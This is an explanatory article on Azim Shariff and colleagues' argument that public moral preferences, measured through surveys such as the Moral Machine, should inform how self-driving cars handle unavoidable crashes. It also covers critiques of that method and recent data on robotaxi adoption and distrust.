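# Azim Shariff on public preferences as an input to machine ethics

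## Azim Shariff and the 2015 proposal to survey the public

Azim Shariff is a Canadian social psychologist at the University of British Columbia. Since 2015 he has argued, with the French psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan, that the companies and governments deciding how self-driving cars behave in a crash should find out what the public considers morally acceptable. They reason that people can refuse a technology whose ethics they reject, and that self-driving cars cannot save lives if nobody buys them or allows them on the road. They also hold that a survey cannot settle what is right.

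Shariff grew up in Vancouver and received his doctorate there in 2010. He joined the University of Oregon, moved to the University of California, Irvine, and returned to Vancouver in July 2018 to take a government-funded chair in moral psychology, according to the University of British Columbia's *Dr. Azim Shariff joins UBC as the Canada 150 Research Chair*. Much of his earlier work concerned religion and its effects on moral behaviour. He came to study the ethics of self-driving cars more or less by accident. In 2012 he was teaching at New York University's campus in Abu Dhabi, where Rahwan was researching artificial intelligence and could find hardly any psychologists to talk to. Rahwan e-mailed him unexpectedly, and that November they met in one of the driverless pods that carry people around Masdar City, an experimental district of Abu Dhabi. Lester (2019) recounts this in *A Study on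 Driverless-Car Ethics Offers a Troubling Look Into Our Values*. The two later brought in Bonnefon, with whom they had already worked, and the three regularly discussed the ethics of self-driving cars on the phone.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan hold this position jointly, and nearly everything they have published on the subject carries all three names. Bonnefon is first author of the 2015 paper that opened the work, and Shariff is first author of two later texts. *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2017) is an essay on why people distrust the cars. *How safe is safe enough* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) studies how much safer than a human driver people want a car to be before they will ride in it. Both concern what keeps people from adopting the technology. This fits Shariff's description of his field in the University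 of British Columbia's *Faculty Q&A*, where one of his sample questions is how moral attitudes affect which self-driving cars people would buy.

### Trolleys, experiments and cars

The 2015 proposal borrows its method from research on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which one person can be sacrificed to save several. The philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) introduced the original case in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. She imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track to another, with five men working on the first and one man on the second. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one man. Yet most people are appalled by a judge who frames and executes an innocent man to stop a mob from killing five hostages, though both choices sacrifice one person to save five. Foot asked which principle separates the two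 cases. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) replaced the driver with a passer-by standing next to a switch, who would kill nobody by doing nothing. She asked why even this person may divert the trolley when a surgeon may not cut up one healthy patient to save five with his organs.

Thomson supported the first step of her argument by remarking that everybody she had asked about the driver's case agreed that turning the trolley was permissible. Researchers in experimental ethics ask such questions systematically, using surveys and experiments to find out what moral judgments people make and what changes them. They randomly assign people to different versions of a dilemma and compare the answers. The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues, for example, put trolley cases to people lying in a brain scanner. Most approved of pulling a switch to divert the trolley, and fewer approved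 of pushing a man off a bridge to stop it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* reserves the label "experimental applied ethics" for studies of what influences judgments about particular practical problems, and gives the work of Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan on cars as its example.

Self-driving cars (the papers say "autonomous vehicles", or AVs) pose a practical problem because their makers write the instructions for a crash months or years before it happens. A human driver reacts in a split second, and nobody expects the reaction to follow a principle worked out beforehand. According to the 2017 essay, manufacturers have the luxury of moral deliberation and therefore the responsibility for it. They cannot avoid that responsibility by leaving such cases out of the software, because a car with no rule for them will still do something, perhaps brake in its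 lane, and somebody will bear the harm. A choice between one life and several is the extreme case. Far more often, the software will shift small amounts of risk between the people inside the car and the people outside it.

### The October 2015 preprint

*Autonomous Vehicles Need Experimental Ethics* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, preprint dated 13 October 2015) begins with three situations in which a self-driving car cannot avoid causing harm. In the first, the car will kill several pedestrians unless it swerves into a single passer-by. In the second, it can kill one pedestrian or swerve and kill its own passenger. In the third, it can kill several pedestrians or its passenger. Shariff and his co-authors argue that unavoidable harm has to fall on someone and that people everywhere treat the distribution of harm as a moral matter, so the control software has to contain moral principles whether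 or not its makers want it to.

The public was already discussing such cases. In 2014 the website Robohub polled its readers on Jason Millar's "Tunnel Problem", in which a car must either hit a child who has tripped in the road or swerve into a tunnel wall and kill its passenger. Of those who chose to answer, 64% wanted the car to go straight and 36% wanted it to swerve. When Shariff and his colleagues wrote their preprint, they could not find a single scientific article on the choices a car must make when harm is unavoidable.

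Shariff and his colleagues set manufacturers and regulators three aims: be reasonably consistent, do not cause public outrage, and do not discourage buyers. Each is easy enough to meet alone, but they are hard to combine. Suppose most people think a car should swerve into one passer-by to save several pedestrians. That fits the utilitarian doctrine that the right act minimises the death toll. A consistent manufacturer would apply the same doctrine when the one person is the passenger. It would then be selling what the papers call a utilitarian car, programmed to minimise total casualties even if that means sacrificing its passenger. But buyers may well prefer a car that puts their own safety first, and a manufacturer that sells them one abandons the principle the public endorsed in the first case and risks public anger in the second.

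A Mercedes-Benz official later provoked such anger by suggesting that a driverless car should save its driver even if several other people would die. The press coverage and public indignation quickly sent the company into damage control. Shariff took the episode as a sign that resistance to non-utilitarian cars "could end up being a big deal", as UC Irvine's *The possibility of outrage over driveless cars* reported.

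The authors consider it a commercial necessity not to discourage buyers, and also a moral imperative because the cars could benefit everyone. They cite a 2014 forecast for the car industry that self-driving cars could eliminate up to 90% of traffic accidents, along with expected improvements in traffic flow and pollution. If that is roughly right, a programming choice that frightens customers away also leads to deaths in ordinary crashes that the unsold cars would have prevented. The argument depends on the forecast and would be much weaker for a technology with small or doubtful benefits.

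Shariff and his co-authors accept that real dilemmas of this kind may be exceedingly rare, but argue that such cases are so emotionally striking that they will get wide publicity and weigh far more in people's decisions than their frequency warrants. Nine days after the date on the preprint, MIT Technology Review covered its findings under a similarly striking headline, *Why Self-Driving Cars Must Be Programmed to Kill* (2015).

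The preprint explains why new surveys were needed even though psychologists had already run a huge number of trolley experiments. In a standard trolley experiment the person deciding is a human being, so it makes no sense to ask whether participants would buy the decision-maker or how they expect a manufacturer to have programmed it. Other questions would have made sense for human drivers, but nobody had thought to ask whether people would accept a law that required sacrificing someone to save others, or whether they would accept it more readily for a machine than for a person. The standard cases also offered little on what Shariff and his co-authors thought was the most striking feature of cases involving self-driving cars, which is that the car might kill its own passenger to save strangers.

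### The three surveys

Shariff and his coauthors ran three online surveys in June 2015, with participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They paid each participant 25 cents. The median age was 30 or 31 in every sample.

The first survey had 402 participants. Each read about a car that could swerve into a barrier, killing its only occupant, to save people on the road. The researchers randomly varied whether the swerve would save one pedestrian or ten, whether a human driver or the car made the decision, and whether participants pictured themselves or a stranger in the seat. Participants then used sliding scales to rate how moral the swerve was and how acceptable a law requiring it would be. Of the three factors, only the number of lives saved affected the moral ratings, which were higher when the swerve saved ten. Participants were generally unwilling to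 see anyone legally required to make the sacrifice, but they minded less if the requirement fell on self-driving cars. The researchers suggest several explanations, among them that a computer can be counted on to obey the law, which avoids the question of how to punish a driver who refuses. An appendix reports that this greater tolerance for a law about cars appeared among participants who imagined a stranger in the seat. Among those who imagined themselves there, the difference between human and machine was too small to detect.

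The second survey, with 310 participants, was about buying the cars. Participants read about three possible programs for the car: always stay on course, always swerve, or choose at random. They divided 100 points among the three according to how moral each was, how willing they would be to buy a car with it, and how comfortable they would be with such cars on the roads where they live. When swerving meant hitting a passer-by, the program that always swerved earned more points if it saved ten people than if it saved one, and it made no difference whether participants were thinking of their own car or someone else's. When swerving meant killing the passenger, participants still gave the swerving program more points if ten lives were at stake, but they gave it fewer as buyers than as people sharing the road with other buyers. Asked what they would buy themselves, they split between the three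 programs.

The later argument builds on this finding, which has weaker support than the others. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size about three times in a hundred, so the result only narrowly passes the usual test of significance in psychology. The points system was also limited because the points had to add up to 100, so participants could rank the three cars against one another but could not say that they would buy none of them. A separate question asked how likely they were to buy a self-driving car, but the authors used it to compare men with women, young people with old, and religious people with less religious people, and did not report whether a car's ethics changed the answer. The survey therefore showed that people like a self-sacrificing car less for themselves than for others, but not that it would keep them from buying a self-driving car.

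In the third survey, 201 people considered the ten-pedestrian case and said what the car ought to do and what they thought future cars would actually do. Seventy-five percent judged it more moral for the car to swerve and kill its passenger, but only 65% expected manufacturers to program cars that way. Participants also answered on a scale from −50 (protect the driver whatever happens) to +50 (save as many people as possible). On average they chose +24 for what was morally appropriate and +8 for what they expected of future cars. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that this reverses the familiar worry from science fiction. Their participants were more afraid of cars that would protect their owners regardless of the harm to everyone else than of cold machines that would sacrifice them for the greater good.

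The authors saw these answers as a sign of a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each person gains by not cooperating. They thought new social norms might eventually persuade buyers, and they called the surveys a first foray. One limitation was that every scenario specified exactly who would die, which no car on a real road could determine in advance. The work led to a paper in *Science* in 2016 and then to the Moral Machine, a website that presented such dilemmas to millions of visitors.

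### What the surveys are for

In the preprint, the authors recommend a "data-driven approach" to identify moral algorithms that people will accept both as citizens and as car owners, but they do not think that polling the public and enforcing the majority opinion can solve these questions. Survey data, they write, will "inform the construction and regulation of moral algorithms for AVs, not dictate them". In the 2016 version, which appears with teaching notes in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, they replaced this recommendation with a call for a "collective discussion" about the algorithms.

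The position therefore consists of two claims. The first is that if the software goes against what citizens find moral or what customers want, fewer people will adopt or tolerate the cars, and the cars will save fewer lives. Evidence about people's behaviour can confirm or refute this prediction. The second is that majority support does not make a rule right, because a majority can be mistaken about ethics. No survey result could establish or refute this second claim, and someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

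The surveys bear directly on two of the three aims, avoiding public outrage and protecting sales, but they cannot supply the third, consistency, because the public's own answers were inconsistent. The same people wanted one kind of car on the road and leaned towards another for themselves. Somebody has to decide which of those wishes should count, and the preprint does not name a procedure for doing so.

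In an interview with Sehgal for the *Brown Political Review*, published in *BPR Interviews*, Shariff said, "I don't think ethics is a democracy." He said the public could be wrong because it lacks the training of professional ethicists. But if experts reach the correct answer and cannot get people to accept it, he said, they might find that nobody buys the technology, "which would negate the whole purpose". He treats survey results as a first indication of how far apart the public and the experts are. After that, either the experts move towards the public or someone finds a way to bring the public towards the experts.

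## The argument that public acceptance limits what can be deployed

The 2015 surveys left a gap in this argument, because they did not show that a car's ethics would stop people from buying it. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016, in *Science*) partly filled it. The paper reports six online surveys of 1,928 US residents in total, run on Mechanical Turk between June and November 2015. Three have the same designs as the preprint's surveys and slightly smaller samples, so they are probably the same surveys after the authors dropped people who failed an attention check. Most of the evidence about buying a car was not in the preprint.

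### Approving of a car and buying it

As in the preprint, about three quarters of participants (76% of 182) thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. A survey of 451 people varied the number of pedestrians from one to 100. Only 23% approved of killing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved until it was about as high as in the ten-pedestrian case.

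Another 259 people imagined themselves in the car, either alone or with a co-worker or family member. Even those who imagined a relative beside them rated the sacrifice as more moral than not. They then rated how likely they would be to buy each kind of car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a self-protective car, which would save its passengers even if ten or twenty pedestrians died, and 19 for a utilitarian car that would sacrifice them and their relative.

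The authors call this a social dilemma. Everyone is a pedestrian some of the time, and everyone shares the road with other people's cars, so participants had reason to want those cars to minimise casualties. But whatever other people drive, each buyer is safer in a car that puts its own passengers first. If both kinds are on sale, few people will choose the utilitarian one, and most people will consider the resulting roads worse. The authors compare this with parents who object to compulsory vaccination to avoid a small perceived risk to their own child, while exposing others to a greater one.

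Governments often solve such problems by making the cooperative choice compulsory, but participants disliked that idea. When 376 people rated whether the law should require a sacrifice, average agreement was below the midpoint of the scale in every version. In a later study, 393 people rated how likely they would be to consider buying a self-driving car with and without a government requirement that it minimise casualties. The median likelihood was 59 without the requirement and 21 with it.

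### How a life-saving rule could cost lives

Shariff and his co-authors concluded that regulation might be necessary but might also backfire. A utilitarian rule would save some lives in crashes where the car has a choice of victims, but it could cause more deaths than it prevents by delaying adoption of the cars.

A safer type of self-driving car can save fewer lives if many people refuse to use it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country has 1,000 road deaths a year when humans do all the driving, and that deaths fall in proportion to the share of driving that self-driving cars take over. If self-protective cars cut the risk of death by 85% and take over 60% of the driving, deaths fall by 0.60 × 0.85, or 51%, to 490 a year. If the government allows only utilitarian cars, which cut the risk by 90% but take over only 20% of the driving because so many people refuse them, deaths fall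 by 0.20 × 0.90, or 18%, to 820 a year. That is 330 more deaths a year than with self-protective cars.

The result reverses if the rule puts off only a few people. Utilitarian cars would match the 51% reduction at an adoption rate of about 57% (0.51 ÷ 0.90), and above that they would save more lives than the self-protective cars. The argument therefore depends on how far demand falls. The utilitarian rule would still save more lives if adoption dropped from 60% to 58%, but not if it dropped to 50%.

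The authors were particularly worried about delay, though lives saved later can eventually make up for those lost during a delay. If utilitarian cars in the example also reached 60% in the end, deaths would fall to 460 a year, 30 fewer than with self-protective cars. At that rate, it would take eleven years to make up for each year spent at 20%.

The surveys did not measure how many customers would be lost. People's median rating of how likely they were to consider buying fell from 59 to 21, which does not mean that two thirds of customers would disappear. The rarer these dilemmas are, the fewer lives a utilitarian rule can save, and the smaller the loss of buyers needed to cancel the gain. But if the dilemmas are very rare, a well-informed buyer has little reason to care which rule the car follows. The argument therefore depends on buyers reacting out of proportion to the danger, as the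 authors expected they would.

### The ethical opt-out

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem* (2020), extend the argument to other machines. They suppose that ethicists have agreed that self-driving cars should always minimise harm, even at their passengers' expense. If customers dislike this so much that they don't buy the cars, the rule saves nobody. The authors call it an ethical opt-out when people refuse to use or allow a machine because they reject the ethics it follows. They argue that policymakers need to know what people find acceptable, whether they intend to accommodate the public or persuade it.

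They note that people can opt out of self-driving cars by not buying them, and of organ donation by not registering as donors or by registering as non-donors. In organ donation, the moral choices are in the scoring rules that some kidney exchange programmes use to rank possible transplants. Before 2016, one American programme gave a 17-year-old patient two points for youth and a patient at the donor's hospital three points for closeness. Another gave 100 points for youth and 25 for closeness. A potential donor can easily understand these priorities and may find one set unacceptable.

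The remaining case is the software that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that one such program, COMPAS, had wrongly predicted reoffending for 38% of the black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 18% of the white defendants who did not. If the two groups reoffend at different rates, no score can both mean the same thing for each group and have the same error rates for each, so someone has to choose between these two kinds of fairness. According to Bonnefon and his co-authors, people who object can vote for judges who promise not to use the software or, in Britain, turn to community bodies such as Sharia councils.

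The sentencing case is much weaker than the others. A defendant cannot decline to be scored. Voting out a judge takes a majority, and most voters never expect to be tried. Sharia councils deal mostly with religious divorce and have no power over criminal sentences. Pedestrians are in a similar position to defendants, because a self-driving car can hit someone who has never bought one or agreed to share the road with it. Neither defendants nor pedestrians can make a product fail by refusing to use it. They have to complain, protest, sue or persuade a government to act, and until they do, a programmer who worries only about sales has no reason to consider their objections.

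This sometimes works. The chapter's example is the bull bar, a rigid metal frame on the front of a car. Buyers were happy with it, but many regulators banned it because it disproportionately harmed pedestrians and people in other vehicles. However, political refusal, unlike a buyer's refusal, depends on organisation and publicity, so the opt-out argument gives manufacturers a stronger reason to please passengers than to protect people outside the car.

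The 2016 results also fit the definition of an ethical opt-out less well than the authors suggest. Participants thought the utilitarian car's ethics were better but still preferred a car that would protect them, so they were not turning it down over its ethics. A manufacturer would lose the sale whatever the reason, but a campaign to convince people that utilitarian cars are right would achieve little, since most already agree.

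### How safe people want the cars to be

People may refuse a self-driving car without thinking about whom it would sacrifice. In their 2021 study, Shariff and colleagues asked only about safety, not about crash dilemmas. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had estimated in 2017 that allowing the cars as soon as they were 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they were nearly perfect, but this estimate assumes that people would use them.

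In a nationally representative survey of 1,745 Americans, only 11% said they would ride in a car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The median respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The better people thought they drove, the safer they wanted the car to be, which makes sense if they were comparing the car with themselves. A further survey of 896 people asked more simply what percentage of drivers they were safer than, and the median answer was 76%.

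Overconfidence was only part of the explanation. People also demanded more of a self-driving car than of a human taxi driver, a tendency that psychologists call algorithm aversion. The researchers tested both explanations in an experiment with 1,925 people, half of whom were told that most people wrongly believe they are better than average, with driving as one example. These participants lowered their rating of their own driving by about 12 percentile points. They also became less demanding of human drivers, but the researchers detected no change in what they demanded of self-driving cars.

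In the surveys, people's overconfidence in their own driving was correlated with their attitude to self-driving cars, but correcting the overconfidence did not change that attitude. This is a reason to doubt that overconfidence slows adoption of the cars, though the idea remains popular. Slotkin (2026), for example, blames slow adoption on the illusion of being an above-average driver in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*.

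Shariff and his co-authors also came to doubt the forecast of up to 90% fewer accidents that their earlier case had relied on. By 2021 they said that forecasting 90% to 94% fewer deaths was overpromising on any reasonable timescale. Such figures come from counting the crashes in which a human made an error, and they hold only if removing the human would have prevented all of those crashes without adding any new kinds. They thought the promises could do harm, because people react especially badly when something that is supposed to protect them hurts them. They suggested that the industry talk more about convenience.

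### Distrust and ridership in 2025 and 2026

When these papers appeared, hardly anyone could ride in a car without a driver. Now people in a number of American cities can order a driverless taxi with their phones. This changes the test of public acceptance somewhat, because people can try a driverless car without buying one, and a passenger who dislikes the ride can take an ordinary taxi home.

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Trust may be rising slightly from a very low level. The motoring association AAA found in 2025 that 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving car, up from 9% a year earlier, according to eDriving. But Gallup found that the share of Americans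 who considered driverless cars the safest option had fallen from 18% in 2018 to 13% in October 2025, as UPI reported.

Meanwhile, the robotaxi business has grown quickly. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 rides in California that month, 50% more than a year earlier, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

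These figures are compatible, because a taxi company can prosper with a small minority of people as customers. In Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, only 5% of 1,280 residents had recently used a driverless ride service, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Companies have put the cars on the road despite widespread distrust. But preventing most crashes would require ordinary drivers to give up driving, and distrust could keep them from doing so. Gallup found that only 19% of Americans would own or lease a driverless car.

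Governments have imposed the more visible limits. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from every freeway in the state, and the company then paused freeway rides everywhere else it operates. According to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026), the order came after three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area and, the next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone incident had caused no collisions or injuries. It was still providing more than half a million rides a week on other streets.

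Another company, Cruise, lost its California permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, according to a California State Assembly paper. The state suspended them in October 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had already hit. The pedestrian had not chosen to ride in a driverless car, so this is an example of the political route. In Britain, opposition extends beyond people's own decisions about whether to ride. When YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 adults whether fully driverless cars should be allowed on British roads, 62% said they should not and 20% said they should.

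### Refusal over safety and refusal over crash ethics

All this supports the general claim that people and governments can hold back a technology they do not accept, but it offers very little support for the narrower claim that they will do so because of whom a car would sacrifice. California restricted Waymo because its cars drove where they should not have been. The company has also recalled its software over flooded roads and stopped school buses, and federal investigators are looking into a January crash in which one of its cars struck a child near a school, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. These complaints are all about bad driving and do not depend on any view about whom a car should save.

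People report similar worries. In a British survey by the insurance comparison site Quotezone, 24% named accidents and safety as their biggest concern, 18% malfunction, 17% the loss of human control, 12% hacking and 11% insurance and liability, according to Swansea Bay News. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that Britons fear job losses most. Some respondents did raise moral objections, along with fears of malfunction and of being trapped inside the car, in a survey of 2,000 UK adults covered by GB News in *Britons avoid driverless cars despite major brands launching trials across London soon*.

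One American poll suggests that some people would refuse a robotaxi even if both problems disappeared. The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report surveyed 2,081 people in March 2026, according to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*. Techyes reported that 56% chose a human-driven taxi and 12% chose a robotaxi that was "100 percent safe", and that a $5 discount raised the robotaxi's share to only 19%. A car that safe would never crash, so it would never have to choose a victim. Respondents may have doubted the promise or simply preferred a human driver, and changing the car's crash ethics would not win over either group.

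Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan had found something similar themselves. For the 2020 chapter they asked people how excited they were about self-driving cars, how afraid, how likely to choose one and how safe they expected the cars to be. Half the participants read three crash dilemmas before answering, and half afterwards. Among the 264 who had never heard of such dilemmas, reading them first made no detectable difference to any of the answers. Bonnefon and colleagues took this as reassurance that their research was not frightening the public. The result also counts against their earlier expectation that rare but vivid dilemmas would strongly influence people's decisions, at least where nobody tells them which rule the car follows.

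Passengers do not usually know that rule. Robotaxi companies do not advertise whom their cars would sacrifice, so customers have not had the chance to choose between a utilitarian car and a self-protective one. The prediction from 2016 is therefore untested so far, but it could still come true if a government imposed a utilitarian rule, or if a widely reported crash made a company's choice obvious.

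The authors warned in 2016 that the gap between 59 and 21 reflected opinion at the start of a new public issue and was "not guaranteed to persist". Experience with the cars may change it. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports that, in a national survey of 8,567 adults in early 2026, 72% of people who had ridden in a self-driving car would be comfortable riding alone in one, against 21% of those who had not. Some of that difference must come from who chooses to ride, since nervous people avoid robotaxis. People who had ridden in the cars were still as likely to want oversight as people who had not, and three in four Americans thought communities should have a say in how transport uses AI.

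## Whether surveys capture what people want

To avoid an ethical opt-out, a manufacturer has to know in advance which crash rules people would refuse. Manufacturers could not learn this from sales figures, because no company sold cars that followed different crash rules. Shariff and his co-authors therefore relied on stated preferences, the choices people report in hypothetical cases. They collected most of these through the Moral Machine, a website opened in June 2016. Critics have objected to the answers the site allowed and to the crashes it described.

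### The Moral Machine

Visitors to the site saw drawings of a self-driving car that could stay on course or swerve. Either choice was certain to kill one group and spare the other, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 of these scenarios. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan were the paper's corresponding authors.

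The scenarios varied nine factors: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or less fit, high or low social status, passengers or pedestrians, pedestrians crossing legally or illegally, and staying on course or swerving. Each session had thirteen scenarios. Twelve tested the first six factors, two for each, and the other was entirely random. The last three factors varied at random in every scenario. A visitor might have to choose between sparing two old women crossing legally and two girls crossing against the light.

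The researchers mixed the factors so that they could apply conjoint analysis, a statistical method that uses people's choices between bundles of features to estimate how much each feature matters. For age, they calculated how often visitors spared young and old characters, averaging over the other features. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for the young. Since one group always lived and the other always died, visitors spared the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%. The other features varied at random, so they cannot explain the gap.

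However, the figure is an average over decisions, so groups with very different preferences could produce it. It would be about the same if every visitor favoured the young three times out of four, or if half always spared the young and the other half ignored age.

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. When the researchers grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their answers, they found three clusters. The Western one contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists mainly of Latin America and places with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where people also cared less about sparing humans over pets.

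The visitors came because the site had gone viral and were not selected to represent their countries. Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what societies prefer. They defended the data by noting that countries culturally closer to the United States gave answers closer to the American ones. Random clicking would not produce that pattern, but the pattern does not show that visitors resembled people who never opened the site. More reassuringly, among the 492,921 visitors who filled in a questionnaire about themselves, neither sex, age, education, income, politics nor religion reversed any of the nine preferences. If men and women, or rich and poor, lean the same way, having too many of one group distorts the results less. But the researchers could not correct for whatever makes a person want to play such a game.

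### The missing answer

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that the Moral Machine gave people no way to say that a car should ignore sex. Respondents had to save either the man or the woman, and the researchers counted the choice towards a preference for one sex. A larger sample would not have solved this problem. Bigman and Gray asked what would happen if the site made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. Bigman and Gray saw no reason to read the results on age, sex and status differently.

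They tested the objection on 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples designed to resemble the two populations. Some participants had to choose, for instance, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The others could also answer that cars should treat the two groups equally. Of those forced to choose, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those offered equal treatment chose it. About 80% chose equal treatment for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

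Bigman and Gray closely reproduced the Moral Machine's results with forced choices, but when they added one more answer option, most of the preferences based on personal features disappeared.

The added answer might have been more appealing because it did not mention killing. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded it to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). The result changed much only for pedestrians who broke the law, with 53.1% preferring to spare the law-abiding. In a third study, 993 people chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, and the other also considered features such as age, sex and status. Most people (89.9%)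 chose the first car.

### The reply and the sliders

Shariff co-wrote the response, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues' *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They accepted that visitors could not explicitly ask for equality, but argued that anyone who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves and decided by some other feature, such as who was crossing legally. If millions had done so, they argued, age would have come last among the nine factors. This is a fair point about the size of the age effect, but using age to break a tie between two deaths is different from wanting a manufacturer to program it in.

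Their main argument was about wording. "Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" sounds kind, but it would be equally accurate to say that the car kills children and elderly people indiscriminately. Even the milder rewording in the second study had reduced the share of people choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. Some of that drop may be due to differences between the participants, since the first study used samples built to resemble two national populations and the second used an American online panel. On sex, fitness and status, well over 80% still chose equality after the rewording, so the wording cannot explain most of the result there.

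The reply also included unpublished data. After their 13 decisions, Moral Machine visitors could open a page with one slider for each factor. On the age slider, they could move towards a baby, towards an elderly person, or to the middle if they thought age should not count. The researchers analysed the sliders of 585,531 visitors. Strong preferences for humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally reappeared. For sex, fitness, staying on course and passengers versus pedestrians, the most common position was the middle. The sliders clearly differed from the scenario decisions only on social status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the scenarios but wanted equal treatment on the slider.

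These sliders are weaker evidence than the number of visitors suggests. Each started at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, calculated from the choices they had just made, rather than in the middle. A visitor who left the age slider alone was therefore counted as confirming the scenario result. The researchers repeated the analysis using only sliders that visitors had moved and found the same pattern. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because people who adjust a given starting value often stop too soon, and these visitors had just spent 13 scenarios choosing between lives. The middle position also wasn't labeled as meaning equality. The result on social status is more convincing, because visitors moved those sliders away from the software's estimate.

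Bigman and Gray's third study has a weakness too. Its second car considered age, sex and status together, so anyone who wanted to favour children but strongly objected to discrimination by status had to reject all three. The 89.9% figure therefore doesn't measure what people think about age alone.

The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. Both found that people want cars to save more lives, and found little explicit support for favouring women, the fit or the rich. They conflict mainly over age, where the two methods produced different results. Bigman and Gray showed that a forced choice can make a weak inclination look like a demand, as it did with social status. The Moral Machine's ranking is therefore a poor guide to which personal features people would want the software to consider. Awad and colleagues raised the possibility that people do not yet have settled views, only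 "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified". If so, neither questionnaire measures views people held before they were asked.

### What equal treatment would mean

An answer in favour of equality still does not tell a programmer what the car should do. Suppose a woman is in the car's path and the only way to save her is to swerve into a man. A car that ignores sex could choose at random, giving each the same chance, or always stay on course, killing the woman because of where she happens to be standing. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, meaning that personal features have no influence on the decision. Impartiality rules out some reasons for choosing a victim, but the programmer needs a further rule to determine the action.

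Paulo and his colleagues tested three impartial rules in dilemmas about age, sex and status: choosing at random, alternating between victims, and staying on course. Participants mainly preferred impartiality, and found staying on course the most attractive way to achieve it. But staying on course can kill more people than necessary. In one of the researchers' examples, a car will kill a mother and child if it goes straight, the child alone if it swerves left, and the mother alone if it swerves right. They suggest combining rules, so that the car first avoids the unnecessary death and then chooses between mother and child at random.

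Researchers have not agreed on a standard questionnaire. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) includes equal treatment as an answer and calls this current best practice, but it equates equal treatment with random choice, the assumption that Paulo and his colleagues reject. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* keeps the forced choice, on the grounds that people reveal more about their priorities by trading features off than by rating each separately. That is a good reason if the aim is to learn how people weigh considerations against each other, but it does not help with someone who thinks a consideration should have no weight.

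How researchers present a crash also affects people's answers. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, compared flat drawings of traffic scenarios with 3D animations. Participants who saw animations gave more weight to physical harm and less to damage to the car. The broad ranking of whom to spare seems to depend less on presentation. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, describe a virtual-reality study in which people driving a simulated car spared humans over animals, groups over individuals and the young over the old, much as Moral Machine visitors had. Those drivers also had to hit something, so their choices do not resolve Bigman and Gray's objection.

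### Certain deaths and small risks

Many critics think the crash scenarios are unrealistic. They require a car going too fast near a crossing with failed brakes, pedestrians who stand still, and software that knows exactly who will die. Real cars have more than two options and much less information. A car also brakes best in a straight line, so swerving may be more dangerous whoever is in the way. According to *The folly of trolleys*, published by the American research institute Brookings, the trolley problem distracts people from how self-driving cars work and from the ethical questions they do raise.

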